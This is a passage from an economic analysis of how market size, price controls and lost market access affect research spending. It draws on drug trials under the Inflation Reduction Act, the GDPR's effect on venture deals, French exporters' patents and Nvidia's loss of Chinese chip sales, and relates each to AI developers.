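NPC's way of choosing trials probably exaggerates the fall. NPC included a trial only if the drug had won approval by March 2026, even if the trial began years before the approval. Suppose companies start 150 trials every month, 100 on drugs already on sale and 50 on new drugs that will eventually be approved. For a month in 2015, nearly all 150 would count. For a month in early 2025, perhaps only 10 of the 50 would be on drugs approved in time, so the count would be 110, a fall of 27 percent even though companies had not changed what they do. Most of the missing trials would be from the latest years, where NPC looks for the effect of the law.

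A comparison within cancer research is less vulnerable to this problem. NPC found that industry trials of small-molecule cancer drugs fell by 40.7 percent and trials of biologics by 36.3 percent. After adjusting for earlier trends, it estimated that small molecules had lost 3.4 more trials a month than biologics. This fits the law's incentives, since small molecules face price negotiation four years sooner. But companies may have replaced some of the lost small-molecule trials with trials of biologics.

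### How the findings fit together

NPC's and Kang's results can both be true, because NPC leaves out trials of drugs that are not yet approved. If companies started fewer trials of approved drugs and more of unapproved ones, the total number of trials could stay the same.

The Inflation Reduction Act gives companies good reason to put money into new drugs rather than new uses for existing pills. A company can sell a pill at full price for nine years after its first approval, before a negotiated price can take effect. Philipson and colleagues say that a new use usually takes another six or seven years to develop. A company that wins approval for a new use in a pill's seventh year may therefore have only two years left at full price, while the same money put into a new drug would get it the full nine years.

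These incentives can depend on narrow details of the law. In 2022 the drug company Alnylam decided not to begin a late-stage trial testing one of its drugs against Stargardt disease, a rare cause of blindness, and blamed the IRA. The drug was already approved for another rare disease, and the original law exempted a drug from price negotiation only if it treated just one rare disease. A successful trial could therefore have exposed the drug to negotiation. In 2025 Congress extended the exemption to drugs that treat several rare diseases.

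Frank and Graham's result is harder to reconcile with Kang's, because companies with drugs in the negotiations probably tend to have high Medicare revenue. For both results to hold, these companies would have had to start fewer trials while spending more on research. Larger trials or more laboratory work could explain this, but neither study tests it.

The evidence counts against an immediate collapse in research spending. Philipson and Durie expected spending to start falling as soon as the bill passed, and a fall anywhere near 23 percent would be hard to miss in company accounts. But it is too early to count lost drugs, and steady research spending is weak evidence about the elasticity, because extra prescriptions may have made up for most of the lower prices, so that the market barely shrank.

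### Europe's lower prices

European governments usually control a drug's price from the day it goes on sale. In England, for example, an agency called NICE weighs a drug's benefits against its cost before the National Health Service routinely pays for it. Ho and Pakes report in a 2024 working paper that US prices are more than 2.5 times those in other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They describe this as an American subsidy to the world drug market. If the richest members all paid one price and companies' total profits stayed the same, US prices would fall by half and prices elsewhere would rise by between 28 and more than 300 percent.

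Joseph Golec and John Vernon compared drug research in the two regions in *European Pharmaceutical Price Regulation, Firm Profitability, and R&D Spending* (2006). Between 1986 and 2004, research spending grew by 8.8 percent a year after inflation in the United States and by 5.4 percent in the European Union. They estimated that slower growth in European prices had resulted in 46 fewer new medicines from European companies and 1,680 fewer European research jobs.

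However, European companies also sell in the United States, and American companies sell in Europe. A German company with a new drug earns American prices on its American sales, so low prices in Germany do not by themselves give it less reason to do research than a rival in New Jersey. Prices could still matter if companies earn more of their revenue at home, or if they prefer to put laboratories in countries with high drug prices. But the United States also had more venture capital and far more public money for biomedical research. And if a European company did not develop a medicine, an American one may have done so instead, in which case the world did not lose it.

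Pamina Koenig and Megan MacGarvie tested whether price controls affect where drug companies invest in *Regulatory policy and the location of bio-pharmaceutical foreign direct investment in Europe* (2011). They note that, in simple theory, a country's price controls should affect how much a global company invests but not where, because it can sell in that country wherever its laboratories are. Yet across 294 investments in 27 European countries between 2002 and 2009, companies were less likely to choose countries with price controls, and countries that tightened their controls attracted relatively less investment. The effect did not extend to factories and was most robust for administrative offices, so it is weak evidence about laboratories.

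In September 2025, the American company Merck, known as MSD in Europe, cancelled a £1 billion research centre already under construction in London. It also said it would close its existing laboratories in the city, cut about 125 jobs, and move the work to the United States. Merck blamed a lack of government investment in the life sciences and the low value that successive British governments had placed on new medicines.

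Prices were probably not the only reason Merck cancelled its London building. Two months earlier, Merck had announced a plan to cut annual costs by $3 billion, and Keytruda, the cancer drug that brought in almost half of its revenue, was due to lose key patents in 2028. The Trump administration was also threatening tariffs on imported drugs, which encouraged companies to announce investments in the United States. Britain accounts for only a few percent of world drug sales, so British prices can hardly have changed what Merck expected to earn from a new medicine. The cancellation put pressure on the British government, which agreed in December 2025 to pay more for new medicines as part of a trade deal with the United States.

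Low European prices probably reduce world research somewhat and also make Europe a less attractive place to do it. The evidence that companies move investment is more direct, but it covers few laboratories. Any effect on the world total has to be calculated, because nobody can observe the research that higher European prices would have paid for. Suppose Europe supplies 20 percent of a company's revenue, and prices there rise by half without reducing the number of patients treated. The company's total revenue then grows by 10 percent. Research would grow by about 2 percent at Dubois and colleagues' elasticity of 0.23, or by 10 percent at an elasticity of 1.

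### A late price cut and a closed market

Losing a market costs a company far more than a price cut late in a product's life. Suppose a drug sells for 14 years, would earn the same revenue each year at full price, and gets a quarter of that revenue from Medicare. Medicare then halves its price from the tenth year, which is roughly the cut that CBO forecast for selected drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *Medicare Price Negotiation Will Disrupt Rebating In Part D*. The company loses an eighth of its revenue in each of the last five years, or 4.5 percent of the lifetime total. Because later revenue is worth less to an investor, the loss falls to 2.7 percent at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. If Medicare had refused to buy the drug from the start, the company would have lost 25 percent.

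The IRA also spares most drugs that companies are unsure about developing. Negotiation applies only to drugs that are already large sellers, so a project with modest prospects loses little or nothing. Losing access to a market, by contrast, reduces revenue from every product, including those that were barely worth developing.

China's national price negotiations cut drug prices sharply but also widen insurance cover for those drugs, which can increase sales. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared trials of these drugs with trials of vaccines, which the policy did not affect, and found that the policy added 0.56 trials per disease per year. A company that loses access to a market gets no extra sales there to offset the lost revenue.

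Companies prefer a lower price to losing the market. A company that refuses to negotiate under the IRA faces a tax of 65 to 95 percent of the drug's sales unless it withdraws its products from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Several companies sued over the law, but all of them agreed to a price in the first two rounds. Ho and Pakes propose that the US government use the same leverage, access to the Medicare market, to influence drug prices around the world.

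## Europe's data protection law and venture funding

In 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union (EU) privacy law, made the European market more expensive to serve without closing it. The software companies it affected resemble AI developers more than drug companies do. Many young software companies have little revenue and depend on venture capital, which specialised funds invest in exchange for shares. Economists have used the law to test how those investors respond when a large market becomes less attractive. Their findings help indicate whether investors would keep funding AI research after a developer lost customers.

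### What the law changed

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. The law covers any information about an identifiable person, such as a name, an email address or a computer's internet address. A 1995 directive already protected such data, but each country had written it into national law in its own way.

Companies' main duties under the law are to keep records of how they use personal data, secure that data, report breaches promptly, and correct or delete a customer's data on request (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, 2024). The law can also reduce revenue. *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the law required app developers to ask permission before using a customer's data to target advertisements.

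Foreign sellers have the same duties as European ones. *Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market* explains that the law protects people in the EU wherever the company handling their data is located, and that fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. An American app maker with French users could therefore avoid the GDPR only by giving up its European users.

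Demirer and colleagues cite surveys that estimate compliance costs at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and up to $70 million for large ones. Some of this cost hardly depends on the number of customers, so it takes a larger share of revenue from small sellers. Suppose compliance costs $2 million. A company that expects to earn $20 million in Europe gives up a tenth of that and stays. A company that expects to earn $1 million does better to leave, so the law affects it much as a closed market would.

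In early 2018, investors also could not easily tell how much a young European company would have to spend to comply. The law requires "appropriate" safeguards but does not say exactly what they are, and large platforms that start-ups rely on, such as Google, announced their own new rules only around the time enforcement began.

### A 26 percent fall in deals

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) summarise the best-known estimate in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*. They used difference-in-differences to compare venture deals for technology start-ups in the EU and the United States, counting each funding round for a company as one deal. The data came from the commercial databases Crunchbase and VentureXpert. After enforcement began, the monthly number of EU deals was 26.1 percent lower relative to the United States. There had been no noticeable difference in trend between the two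 before 2016.

The details fit the idea that the law was responsible. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from the full study's publisher, reports on data from January 2014 to April 2019. Deals fell by about 31 percent for start-ups that rely heavily on data and by 34 percent for early-stage start-ups. Start-ups selling to consumers lost more than those selling to businesses. Deals for consumer start-ups began to fall after the EU adopted the law, while deals for business-facing ones fell only once enforcement began.

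The 26 percent drop attributed to GDPR is a drop in the number of EU venture capital deals relative to the United States, though it is often misquoted as a drop in investment. *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, presents it this way. A deal can be worth $200,000 or $200 million, so the number of deals does not show how much money was invested.

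AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* reports that total investment in EU start-ups was flat from 2017 to 2018, while investment in the United States and elsewhere rose by 50 percent. EU investment therefore fell by a third relative to investment elsewhere.

### Whether the missing deals moved

A relative fall of 26 percent can come about in several ways. Suppose that the EU and the United States each had 100 deals a month before the law:

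| What happens next | EU deals | US deals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| European deals disappear | 74 | 100 | 174 |
| Investors move 15 deals to the US | 85 | 115 | 200 |
| The US grows and Europe does not | 100 | 135 | 235 |

In every row, the EU has about 26 percent fewer deals relative to the United States. This lowers total funding only if the missing European deals never happen, not if investors move them elsewhere.

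Some European deals probably disappeared or moved. AdExchanger reports that the number of deals in the EU fell by about a third, while the United States and the rest of the world saw slight increases.

A second comparison suggests that investors did not simply move deals from the EU to the United States. Jia and colleagues compared the EU with other countries, including Canada, China, India and Israel, and found a similarly large fall. If investors had moved 15 of every 100 European deals to the United States and changed nothing else, EU deals would have fallen 26 percent relative to the United States but only 15 percent relative to the other countries. Investors could still have spread the money over many countries, or put it into something other than start-ups.

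None of these studies estimates the change in worldwide venture funding. Jia and colleagues use the rest of the world only as a comparison group. They suggest that when one country tightens its data rules, another that usually invests abroad may keep more money for its own start-ups, which gives each country a reason to keep its rules lax. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone acts in their own interest and all may end up worse off.

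The comparison with the United States could also make the loss look too small. American start-ups with European customers have to comply with the GDPR too, so the law may have reduced their funding. The studies do not show whether this downward bias is larger than the upward bias from moved deals.

Investors also changed what they funded within Europe. AdExchanger reports that European start-ups working on privacy and data security received 50 percent more investments per month after the EU announced the law. Those extra deals were too few to make up for the decline elsewhere.

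### American investors in Europe

A later study by Jia and colleagues compares foreign and domestic investors, though three versions of the work give somewhat different results. In their 2021 summary, they reported that EU start-ups had 22.2 percent fewer deals with foreign investors, relative to American start-ups, but only 12.1 percent fewer with investors from their own country.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, NBER working paper, April 2025) narrowed the question to American and European investors, using nearly 98,000 deals from 2014 to 2019. Relative to deals in the United States, EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 percent in number and 13.2 percent in value. Deals in which only Europeans invested fell by 8.8 percent in number.

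Distance probably explains much of the difference. The lead investor normally checks a start-up's prospects and negotiates the terms, and an investor in Berlin can judge more easily than one in California what a German regulator will accept. After the law took effect, Americans more often joined deals led by Europeans, and the average distance between a start-up and its lead investor shrank by 14 percent.

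The effect weakened over time. In the first ten months, deals with American investors fell by as much as 26 percent, but by the end of 2019 the gap was about 15 percent. Some of the fall may therefore have been a reaction to uncertainty, which eased as investors learned how regulators would apply the law. The effect is hard to measure after 2019 because the pandemic began soon after. AdExchanger reports that deals in the EU then dropped by half and stayed low through 2020, while American deals recovered.

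NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of the working paper, puts the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year. ITIF puts the gap in venture investment between the United States and Europe at $1.21 trillion from 2015 to 2024, or about $120 billion a year. The lost American investment would account for little more than 1 percent of that gap.

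The newest version has the same title, but Yongjang Kyle Seo replaces Jian Jia as an author. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) switch to a triple-difference design. They compare industries that are more and less exposed to data rules, then compare that difference between Europe and the United States.

Suppose deals in data-heavy industries fall from 100 to 80 in Europe, deals in other European industries fall from 100 to 90, and American deals do not change. The difference-in-differences estimate of the loss in data-heavy industries would be 20 percent. The triple-difference estimate would be 11 percent, because it compares 80 with 90 on the assumption that something in Europe other than the law caused the fall that both groups share.

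Using this method, Jin and colleagues find that deals with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2 percent in the exposed European industries. This is stronger evidence that data rules were responsible, because the method cancels out any general slowdown in Europe. But it also cancels out any harm the law did equally to all European start-ups. Like the comparisons between drug categories, it also double-counts money that moves from exposed industries to others.

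The April abstract reported that American investors made fewer deals and invested less in the EU. The new abstract puts more emphasis on their role, reporting that they led deals less often and were less often a start-up's only investor. European start-ups may have lost some American advice and contacts as well as money.

The April version comes closest to evidence on AI companies. It puts start-ups tagged "AI" in a data-related group with those tagged "apps", "social media" and "e-commerce". Its estimates imply that American-led deals fell by about 25 percent in this group and 15 percent among other European start-ups. It gives no separate figure for AI, and the data end three years before the release of ChatGPT. An AI start-up in 2018 might have sold software that predicted which customers would cancel a subscription, and building that software required far less money than training a frontier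 model.

### From funding to products

Venture funding is also a loose measure of research. A start-up that raises $10 million may spend half of it on salespeople, and one that raises less may cut advertising before it lays off engineers. Other studies look at what companies made after the law took effect.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports the most dramatic result. The researchers followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law led about a third of available apps to leave. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Many of the lost apps may have had hardly any users, but the researchers also modeled the market and estimated that the GDPR would reduce total app use by about a third in the long run.

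Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google had removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced that it would require apps to meet a newer technical standard, and it then began its first large removal of outdated apps. Its store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR began to be enforced. Apple, which had always removed old apps, saw no comparable drop. Its store shrank by about 8 percent before the law took effect and by about 10 percent over the following quarters.

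Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies and decided that the timing did not fit, but the Oxford researchers say they missed Google's removal of old apps. The comparison with Apple is persuasive because the GDPR applied equally to apps in both stores, so it cannot easily explain why only Google's store lost a third of them. The fall in new apps is better evidence that the GDPR had an effect, since removing old apps does not stop anyone from releasing new ones. However, Google had also tightened its checks on apps and changed its search results, which may have discouraged some developers.

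Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, used survey answers from 2011 to 2020 and found a change in the type of innovation at German companies. Almost every company in Germany handles personal data, so they could not find a group unaffected by the law. Instead, they matched companies whose managers said data protection rules affected their innovation with similar companies whose managers said the rules did not.

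Total innovation output did not change significantly, but the share of sales from improvements to existing products rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the share from radically new products fell by 0.9 points. Blind and colleagues suggest that the law made companies reorganise their data, which helped them improve existing products, while compliance work left fewer resources for entirely new ones.

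This is only weak evidence that research spending held up. Blind and colleagues adjusted for what each company put into innovation, so their result describes what companies got out of a given effort. If a company had cut its research budget because of the GDPR and developed fewer new products as a result, the adjustment would have hidden much of that decline. Their data also cover only three years after enforcement began, which is too short for some new products to reach customers.

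Demirer and colleagues measured companies' data storage and computing, using records for 2015 to 2021 from a large cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet. Two years after the law took effect, EU companies stored 25.7 percent less data than comparable American ones and used 15.4 percent less computing. Computing fell because companies mostly use it together with data and cannot easily replace one with the other.

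The fall in computing covers the ordinary work of thousands of companies in software, services and manufacturing, so it may not reflect a change in AI research. For example, a shop that keeps fewer customer records needs less computing to process them, whether or not it does any research. The study also excludes multinational companies, and therefore any large developer that operates on both sides of the Atlantic.

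Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR made data about 22 percent more expensive to use. Because data is a small part of most companies' costs, total production costs rose by only 0.6 percent in software and less in the other industries. A cost increase this small seems unlikely to explain a 26 percent fall in venture deals.

The two results can be reconciled, though. The 0.6 percent covers only costs that vary with production, so it omits much of a start-up's one-time spending, such as redesigning its product. The cost of data also rose less for larger companies. Investors may have expected compliance to cost more than it did, which would help explain why some Americans returned. The law was probably a serious problem for some new companies and a minor expense for most established ones.

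### Start-ups and developers outside Europe

Most of these studies group companies by where they are based, not by where they sell. A start-up in Boston counts as American even if half its customers are French, so the 26.1 percent figure does not measure how companies outside Europe responded to a more expensive European market.

In *Does EU-Consumer Privacy Harm Financing of US-App-Startups?*, Kircher and Förderer (2021) compared American app start-ups that the GDPR affected with American start-ups that it did not. The affected start-ups raised less venture capital and were more likely to close. This is direct evidence that a change in one market can reduce funding for companies on another continent. It also suggests that American start-ups are an imperfect comparison group for European ones.

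The most successful foreign sellers may have gained. *Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market* examined the lists of top apps in Apple's store over 26 months between 2017 and 2019. After the GDPR took effect, apps from outside the EU took a larger share of places on the European lists. The change was greatest in countries where people cared most about privacy. It was also larger for free apps, which tend to raise more privacy concerns. The study's explanation is that the law made Europeans more willing to trust foreign apps. This is consistent with Kircher and Förderer's findings, because a few popular apps can gain users while the average app start-up finds it harder to raise money.

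The case also does not provide an elasticity that could apply to AI developers, because the venture studies do not measure how much expected revenue or profit the start-ups lost. A 26 percent fall in deals would mean an elasticity of about 5 if the law reduced what investors expected a European start-up to earn by 5 percent, but just under 1 if it reduced it by 30 percent.

There is fairly good evidence that the GDPR made it harder for European start-ups to raise venture capital for at least a year and a half, especially for young companies that relied on data and American investors. The evidence that Europe lost research is much weaker, and the evidence that the world did is weaker still. A ban on AI imports would also distribute the harm differently, because it would protect European developers from competition and take customers from those abroad, whereas the GDPR imposed costs on European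 start-ups in their home market.

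## French exporters and demand from abroad

An AI developer shut out of a foreign market is in much the same position as a manufacturer that loses its export orders. Customs records list what each manufacturer sells in each country, so economists can see which firms depend on which markets. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2022), in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation*, used such records to test whether French manufacturers invent more when foreign demand grows.

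They linked customs, tax and patent records up to 2012 and followed the 5,308 manufacturers that had applied for at least one patent. They counted only the first application for each invention, so a firm does not look more inventive just because it protects the same invention in more countries.

### Demand that the firm did not create

Simply comparing exports with patents would be misleading, because a firm with a good invention wins customers abroad. Aghion and colleagues instead estimated how much demand had changed in the markets that each firm already served. They treated each product in each country as a separate market and calculated:

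demand shock = sum over markets of (market's share of the firm's initial sales × growth in that market's imports from outside France)

Suppose a French firm sells €10 million of bottling machines in 1994: €5 million at home, €3 million in Germany and €2 million in Brazil. Germany's imports of these machines from countries other than France then rise from €95 million to €105 million. The study divides the change by the average of the two years, which gives growth of 10 percent. Brazil's fall by 5 percent. The firm's demand shock is 0.3 × 10 minus 0.2 × 5, or 2 points, which means a rise in foreign demand equivalent to 2 percent of the firm's total sales.

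The firm could hardly have caused this change in measured demand. If it invents a better machine and wins German customers, the measure excludes the extra imports because they come from France. If it uses the invention to enter Italy, Italy still has no weight in the measure, because the shares stay at their 1994 values. The results also hold without the markets in which a firm had more than a tenth of sales, where it might have been big enough to affect what other countries sold.

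A new technology could still increase both worldwide demand for bottling machines and French research on them. To reduce this problem, Aghion and colleagues compared firms only with others in the same sector and year, and they got similar results when they defined sectors much more narrowly. Patents also did not tend to rise in the four years before a shock, which they would have done if the inventions had come first.

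### More patents, a few years later

Sales and employment responded almost at once. For each 1-point rise in demand, sales grew by about 0.5 percent and employment by about 0.3 percent by the end of the following year. Patents took two to five years to respond. In a 2018 version of the paper, Aghion and colleagues had put the delay at three to five years.

A 1-point rise in demand led to about 62 more patents across all the firms, compared with an average total of 7,637, which is an elasticity of 0.81. A second statistical method put the increase at 171 patents, an elasticity of 2.2. Elasticities based on how often later patents cited the inventions varied more widely, from 0.39 to 4.5. There is therefore much firmer evidence that patents rise with demand than there is about the size of the increase.

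The 0.81 elasticity is with respect to demand in a firm's original markets. The firm's sales changed only about half as much as that demand, so the elasticity with respect to actual sales is about 1.6. One likely reason sales changed less is that firms shifted sales between markets, which the 0.81 already allows for.

Suppose a firm loses a market that provides 20 percent of its revenue and recovers half of that revenue elsewhere. Applying an elasticity of 0.81 to the full 20 percent loss implies that patents fall by about 16 percent, as does applying an elasticity of 1.6 to the net loss of 10 percent. But applying 0.81 to the net loss gives a fall of only 8 percent, because it counts the recovered revenue twice.

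Firms probably raised their research spending before the two-year delay was over, because they had to choose a project, do the research and prepare an application. The study does not measure spending.

Like the drug studies, this one may count research that only moved between firms, for example when a firm with growing markets hires engineers from a French rival.

### Stronger firms and weaker rivals

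Aghion and colleagues also split firms by productivity, measured as value added per worker at the start of the period. Among firms above the median for their sector, a 1-point rise in demand led to about 63 more patents, which accounts for essentially all of the effect. Among the less productive firms, the increase was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. But sales and jobs initially grew by similar amounts in both groups, so the less productive firms did get extra customers.

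The researchers explain this with a model in which firms do research to lower their production costs. A saving of €1 per machine is worth €10,000 to a firm that sells 10,000 machines but only €1,000 to one that sells 1,000. When a market grows, the reward for research therefore rises most at the largest firms. But a growing market also attracts rivals. In the model, a firm's output is

output = L(a − cλ) / 2b

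Here L is the number of customers, c is the firm's cost per unit, λ is the strength of competition, and a and b describe how much customers want the product. Suppose a is 10 and L, λ and 2b are all 1. A firm with a cost of 2 then produces 8 units, and a firm with a cost of 8 produces 2. If the number of customers grows by 10 percent and competition by 5 percent, the low-cost firm's output rises to 8.69 while the high-cost firm's falls to 1.76. These changes give the low-cost firm more reason to do research and the high-cost firm less.

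The model fits the results, but the study does not test it against other explanations, such as that weaker firms had good ideas but lacked the money to develop them.

### When demand falls

Aghion and colleagues write that a 1 percent contraction in export demand would lead to 62 fewer patents. They estimated a single effect for rises and falls, so they are assuming that a fall in demand has an equal and opposite effect to a rise. Most of the demand shocks they studied were also small. The average was a rise of 1.1 points, only a quarter were below −0.2 points, and they excluded the most extreme 2.5 percent at each end.

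Losing a whole market, as Nvidia largely did in China, is a far larger event. The measure divides the change in imports by the average of the two years, so a fall to zero counts as −200 percent. If a country that provided 20 percent of a firm's sales stopped importing its product altogether, the shock would therefore be −40 points. If the country shut out only French firms, the measure would not capture the closure, because it counts only imports from countries other than France.

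In the model, a smaller market reduces research most at the leading firms, which have the most output to lose. Rivals also leave the market, which partly offsets the loss for weaker firms. Firms shut out of a closed market do not get this benefit, because local rivals keep selling there and the excluded firms compete harder for customers elsewhere.

Maczulskij (2025), in *Global Demand, Local Ideas*, applied the same method to Finnish exporters and estimated the effect of falling demand separately. A 10-point fall in demand over four or five years was associated with about 0.38 fewer granted patents a year per firm, compared with an average of 0.5. A 10-point rise was associated with about 0.05 more.

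Falling demand therefore had about seven times the effect on patents that rising demand had, but the difference may come more from how sales responded than from how research did. A 10-point fall in demand reduced sales by about 6 percent, while a 10-point rise increased them by only about 1 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. For a given change in sales, patents changed by similar amounts in both directions.

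Granted patents are also an awkward measure over so short a period because patent offices can take years to examine an application. Some of the drop in grants may reflect research done before demand fell. Applications fell too, but not by a statistically significant amount.

Maczulskij found no significant effect on research spending, but the estimate is so imprecise that this is only weak evidence that spending held up. The point estimate is that a 10-point fall in demand reduces a firm's research spending by about a quarter, though the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to more than 40 percent.

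The Finnish study also gives some support to the idea that weaker firms lack money. Rising demand was followed by significantly more patents only at firms that were more productive or had stronger finances. But this difference between financially strong and weak firms could be due to chance.

### Customers at home and abroad

The French study could not test whether home demand matters as much as foreign demand, because French inventions also affect what French customers buy. Dechezleprêtre and Glachant (2014), in *Does foreign environmental policy influence domestic innovation?*, compared the two kinds of demand for wind power in 28 OECD countries from 1991 to 2008. Wind power then cost more than coal or gas, so most of the demand came from government support, such as guaranteed prices. The researchers measured demand by how much wind generation each country added each year.

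One more wind farm of typical size led to about 0.21 more inventions in the country that built it and about 0.016 more in each of the others. Dechezleprêtre and Glachant put the ratio of the domestic effect to the effect in each other country at 12. An earlier version of *Does foreign environmental policy influence domestic innovation?* put it at 28, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

Foreign demand still mattered more in total, because the foreign market was on average about 30 times larger than the home market. A 10 percent increase in foreign demand raised a country's inventions by 5.5 to 6.5 percent, while a 10 percent increase in home demand raised them by 0.5 percent. If demand grew by 10 percent everywhere, inventions would grow by 6 to 7 percent, which is close to the lower French estimate.

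The wind farm led to a total of about 0.45 inventions across the 27 other countries, twice as many as at home. This supports the demand-side theory's claim that a country can affect research done abroad.

The ratio of 12 could arise even if firms valued domestic and foreign revenue equally, because the wind study counts all demand in a country, including orders that go to other firms. Suppose a Danish firm supplies 60 percent of the turbines in Denmark and 5 percent of those in other countries. A new wind farm in Denmark then brings it 12 times as much business as one of the same size abroad. The French study avoids this problem by weighting each market by what the firm sells there.

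Dechezleprêtre and Glachant attribute the gap to barriers that keep inventions from spreading. They found that inventors took out more wind patents in countries that protected patents better and had fewer controls on foreign investment. The barriers are different for AI models. A developer can serve customers abroad over the internet without shipping anything, but a government can block that service quickly.

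The effect of foreign demand is hard to isolate. Each country's foreign demand is the world total minus the country's own demand, so it is nearly the same for every country and moves with other worldwide changes. A second measure, which gives more weight to markets that are easier to enter, varies more between countries and gives a similar result.

Evidence from other technologies is mixed. According to Dechezleprêtre and Glachant, Peters and colleagues found that foreign demand had a smaller effect on solar power inventions, and Popp found that inventors of pollution controls for coal plants responded to regulation at home but not to regulation abroad.

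### From manufacturers to AI developers

More customers probably increase the reward for AI research too, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. Similarly, a cheaper way to make a machine is worth more to a firm that makes many of them. The estimated effect for the more productive French firms was about one and a half times the average. Frontier developers look more like those firms than the weaker ones, so the average may understate their response.

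The delay of two to five years is more specific to manufacturing. A machine maker may need years to design and patent a product, while AI developers release new models every few months and can move chips between projects within days. A developer could therefore cut research soon after losing a market, although data centre contracts would limit its initial savings.

Competition also works differently when there are few developers. The French model assumes so many firms that none considers how a particular rival will respond. It also leaves out research that firms do to escape competition, so in the model a firm that loses market share always does less research. A frontier developer that loses a market may instead protect its research budget for fear of falling behind, and cut marketing or customer support first. Because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, a growing market may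 also attract fewer new rivals than it would in furniture or machine tools.

Patents are a poor measure of AI research because developers keep much of their work secret. The French records can also miss research by multinational companies. A group may manufacture in France and do its research elsewhere, so a fall in French exports could reduce research that the records leave out. Aghion and colleagues think this makes their estimates too low.

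## Nvidia and the loss of the Chinese market

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. Since 2022 it has lost most of its access to Chinese buyers of those chips, because the US government restricted exports and the Chinese government later discouraged purchases. Nvidia's case is valuable because most of the evidence on market size and research comes from markets that grew, and because the company publishes its research spending every quarter. But it lost Chinese buyers during a boom in demand for AI chips almost everywhere else.

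### How the market closed

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the technology for making them. Nvidia began selling weaker versions there. A year later the government tightened its limits to cover those versions too, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts it had made or ordered and no longer expected to sell.

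The Trump administration reversed course that summer, agreeing to license the H20 and asking for 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were warning companies against the chip on security grounds. According to Game Industry Library (2026), Chinese antitrust regulators also made a preliminary finding that Nvidia, by selling weakened chips to comply with US rules, had broken the terms on which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of network equipment.

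Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter to October 2025. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, told investors that large orders "never materialized", and she blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China (Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025)).

Late in 2025 Donald Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, and in January 2026 officials began reviewing applications case by case. Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. In July, Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported that more Chinese companies had licences but deliveries were still negligible.

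Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2 percent of its revenue. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had no plans to ship more. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Research spending kept growing

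Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 covers most of 2025. Its annual accounts give these figures:

| Fiscal year | Revenue from China | Share of total | Charge from the H20 rule | Total revenue | Research spending | Research as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3bn | 20.2% | none | $60.9bn | $8.7bn | 14.2% |
| 2025 | $25.0bn | 19.2% | none | $130.5bn | $12.9bn | 9.9% |
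| 2026 | $19.7bn | 9.1% | $4.5bn | $215.9bn | $18.5bn | 8.6% |

The figures for China are only a rough guide to market access. Nvidia's *Segment Information* assigns revenue to the country where a customer has its headquarters, which may not be where the chips go. Chips that a Chinese company installs in Malaysia count as Chinese revenue, while chips that a Taiwanese manufacturer builds into servers for a Chinese company count as Taiwanese. The figures also cover other products, such as chips for video games. All three years in the table came after the first US limits, so the market was not fully open in any of them.

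In fiscal 2026, Nvidia's revenue from China fell by $5.4 billion, or 21 percent, while its revenue from the rest of the world grew by $91 billion. Its research spending rose by 43 percent but fell as a share of revenue because revenue grew faster.

Nvidia's quarterly accounts show no pause in research spending after the H20 rule either. The company spent $3.7 billion on research in the quarter before the rule and $4.0 billion in the quarter when the rule began. Spending rose to $4.3 billion, $4.7 billion and $5.5 billion over the next three quarters, then to $6.3 billion in the quarter to April 2026, so growth, if anything, sped up.

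Nvidia also had plenty of cash. In the quarter to October 2026, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, far more than it spent on research in all of fiscal 2026. So if losing China has held back its research, the cause is probably a smaller expected reward rather than a shortage of money.

### Forecasts of research cuts

Chip companies had warned that losing China would force them to cut research. Varas and Varadarajan (2020), in *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, made the best-known forecast. They work for the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, commissioned the study. They considered two scenarios:

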